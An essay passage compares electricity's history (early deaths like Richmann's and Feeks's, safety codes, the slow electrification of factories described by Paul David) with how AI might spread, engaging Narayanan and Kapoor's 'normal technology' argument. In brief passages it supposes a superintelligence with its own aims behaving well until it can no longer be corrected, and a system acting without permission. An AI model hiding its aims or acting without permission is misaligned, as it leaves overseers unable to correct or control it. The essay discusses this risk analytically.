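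Electricity also has no aims. It doesn't try to get around safety rules, and it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching, so people could learn how to handle it from their accidents.

Franklin wrote that he thought the man in his sentry-box test would be in no danger, though he also described a safer version. In 1753 Georg Wilhelm Richmann, a physicist in St Petersburg, was measuring the charge on an iron rod during a storm when lightning came down the rod and killed him. Other experimenters became more careful. In October 1889 a lineman, John Feeks, died on the overhead wires in Manhattan in front of a lunchtime crowd, and the city soon began cutting down dangerous wires. American insurers and engineers set up a testing laboratory in 1894 and a national electrical code in 1897.

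This worked because each accident killed few people and the same physics applied to every wire. One mistake with a superintelligence could do much more harm. If the system had aims of its own, it might also behave well until people could no longer correct it, leaving no small accident to learn from. People can study the accidents that weaker AI systems will have first, but the lessons will help only if a superintelligence fails in similar ways. But a cooperative superintelligence might find dangers faster than people did and write a better safety code before anyone died.

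### Why factories took forty years

Some economists draw the opposite lesson from electricity, that even a very useful technology changes the world slowly. Their main source is the economic historian Paul David, who described the electrification of American factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long iron shafts under the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Owners built several storeys high to keep the shafts short. The shafts kept turning even if only one machine was in use. When they first tried electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big motor and left the shafts in place, which saved a little power. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build cheaper factories on one floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping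 the rest.

Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving machinery in American factories, and they did not supply half until around 1920. In the 1920s, manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the decade before. David attributes roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of motors.

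The owners who waited had good reasons, since electricity was expensive at first, architects and engineers had to learn how to plan the new factories, and the old buildings still worked. Suppose that in 1900 a superintelligence had given every owner a perfect plan and cheap power. If factories last 40 years and owners replace them only when they wear out, one in forty changes over each year, and half have changed after 20 years. If manufacturers also expand their capacity by 4 per cent a year, and everything new is electric, motors reach half of total capacity in about ten years. On these invented but plausible figures, perfect knowledge would have saved around half of the time. Industries that were growing quickly did electrify first, because they were building new factories anyway.

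### Will AI spread as slowly?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use David's history to argue that AI will have large effects only when organisations rearrange their work around it, and that people and institutions can change only so fast. They accept that about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but point out that most used it so little that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

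The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI is already spreading quickly, even in fields where Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution. Doctors, for instance, had started using chatbots at work without waiting for hospitals to reorganise, whereas a factory worker in 1900 couldn't bring in their own electric motor.

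There is a simple way to compare the speed of AI's spread with that of the motors. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the quantity

ln(s / (1 − s))

rises by the same amount each year, where s is the share that has adopted. For factory motors it rose by about 0.14 a year between 1899 and 1920. Continuing that curve gives 78 per cent for 1929, close to what happened. Suppose a survey found that the share of firms using AI had risen from 20 to 25 per cent in a year. That would be a rise of about 0.29, and at that rate a technology goes from 5 to 50 per cent in about ten years, compared with 21 for the motors.

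Such a survey would overstate AI's adoption relative to that of motors, because the figure for motors measures how much of the work they did, whereas a firm might count as using AI if two employees draft letters with it. Heavy use doesn't guarantee much more finished work. The developers whom Demirer and colleagues followed wrote about 17 times as much code with AI tools but released software only 1.3 times as often. So far, many users of AI may resemble the owners who just replaced the steam engine with a motor.

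Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a strong reason to doubt that a superintelligence would transform existing companies within months. It suggests that people will take longer to put the system to use, but it doesn't change the lower bound on what the system could do. It also applies less to a system that doesn't depend on existing companies. Many copies of a skilled worker could staff new firms from the start, with no equivalent of old factory shafts to remove, though they would still need customers, permits and buildings. The argument doesn't apply to a system that acts without permission, because such a system doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it.
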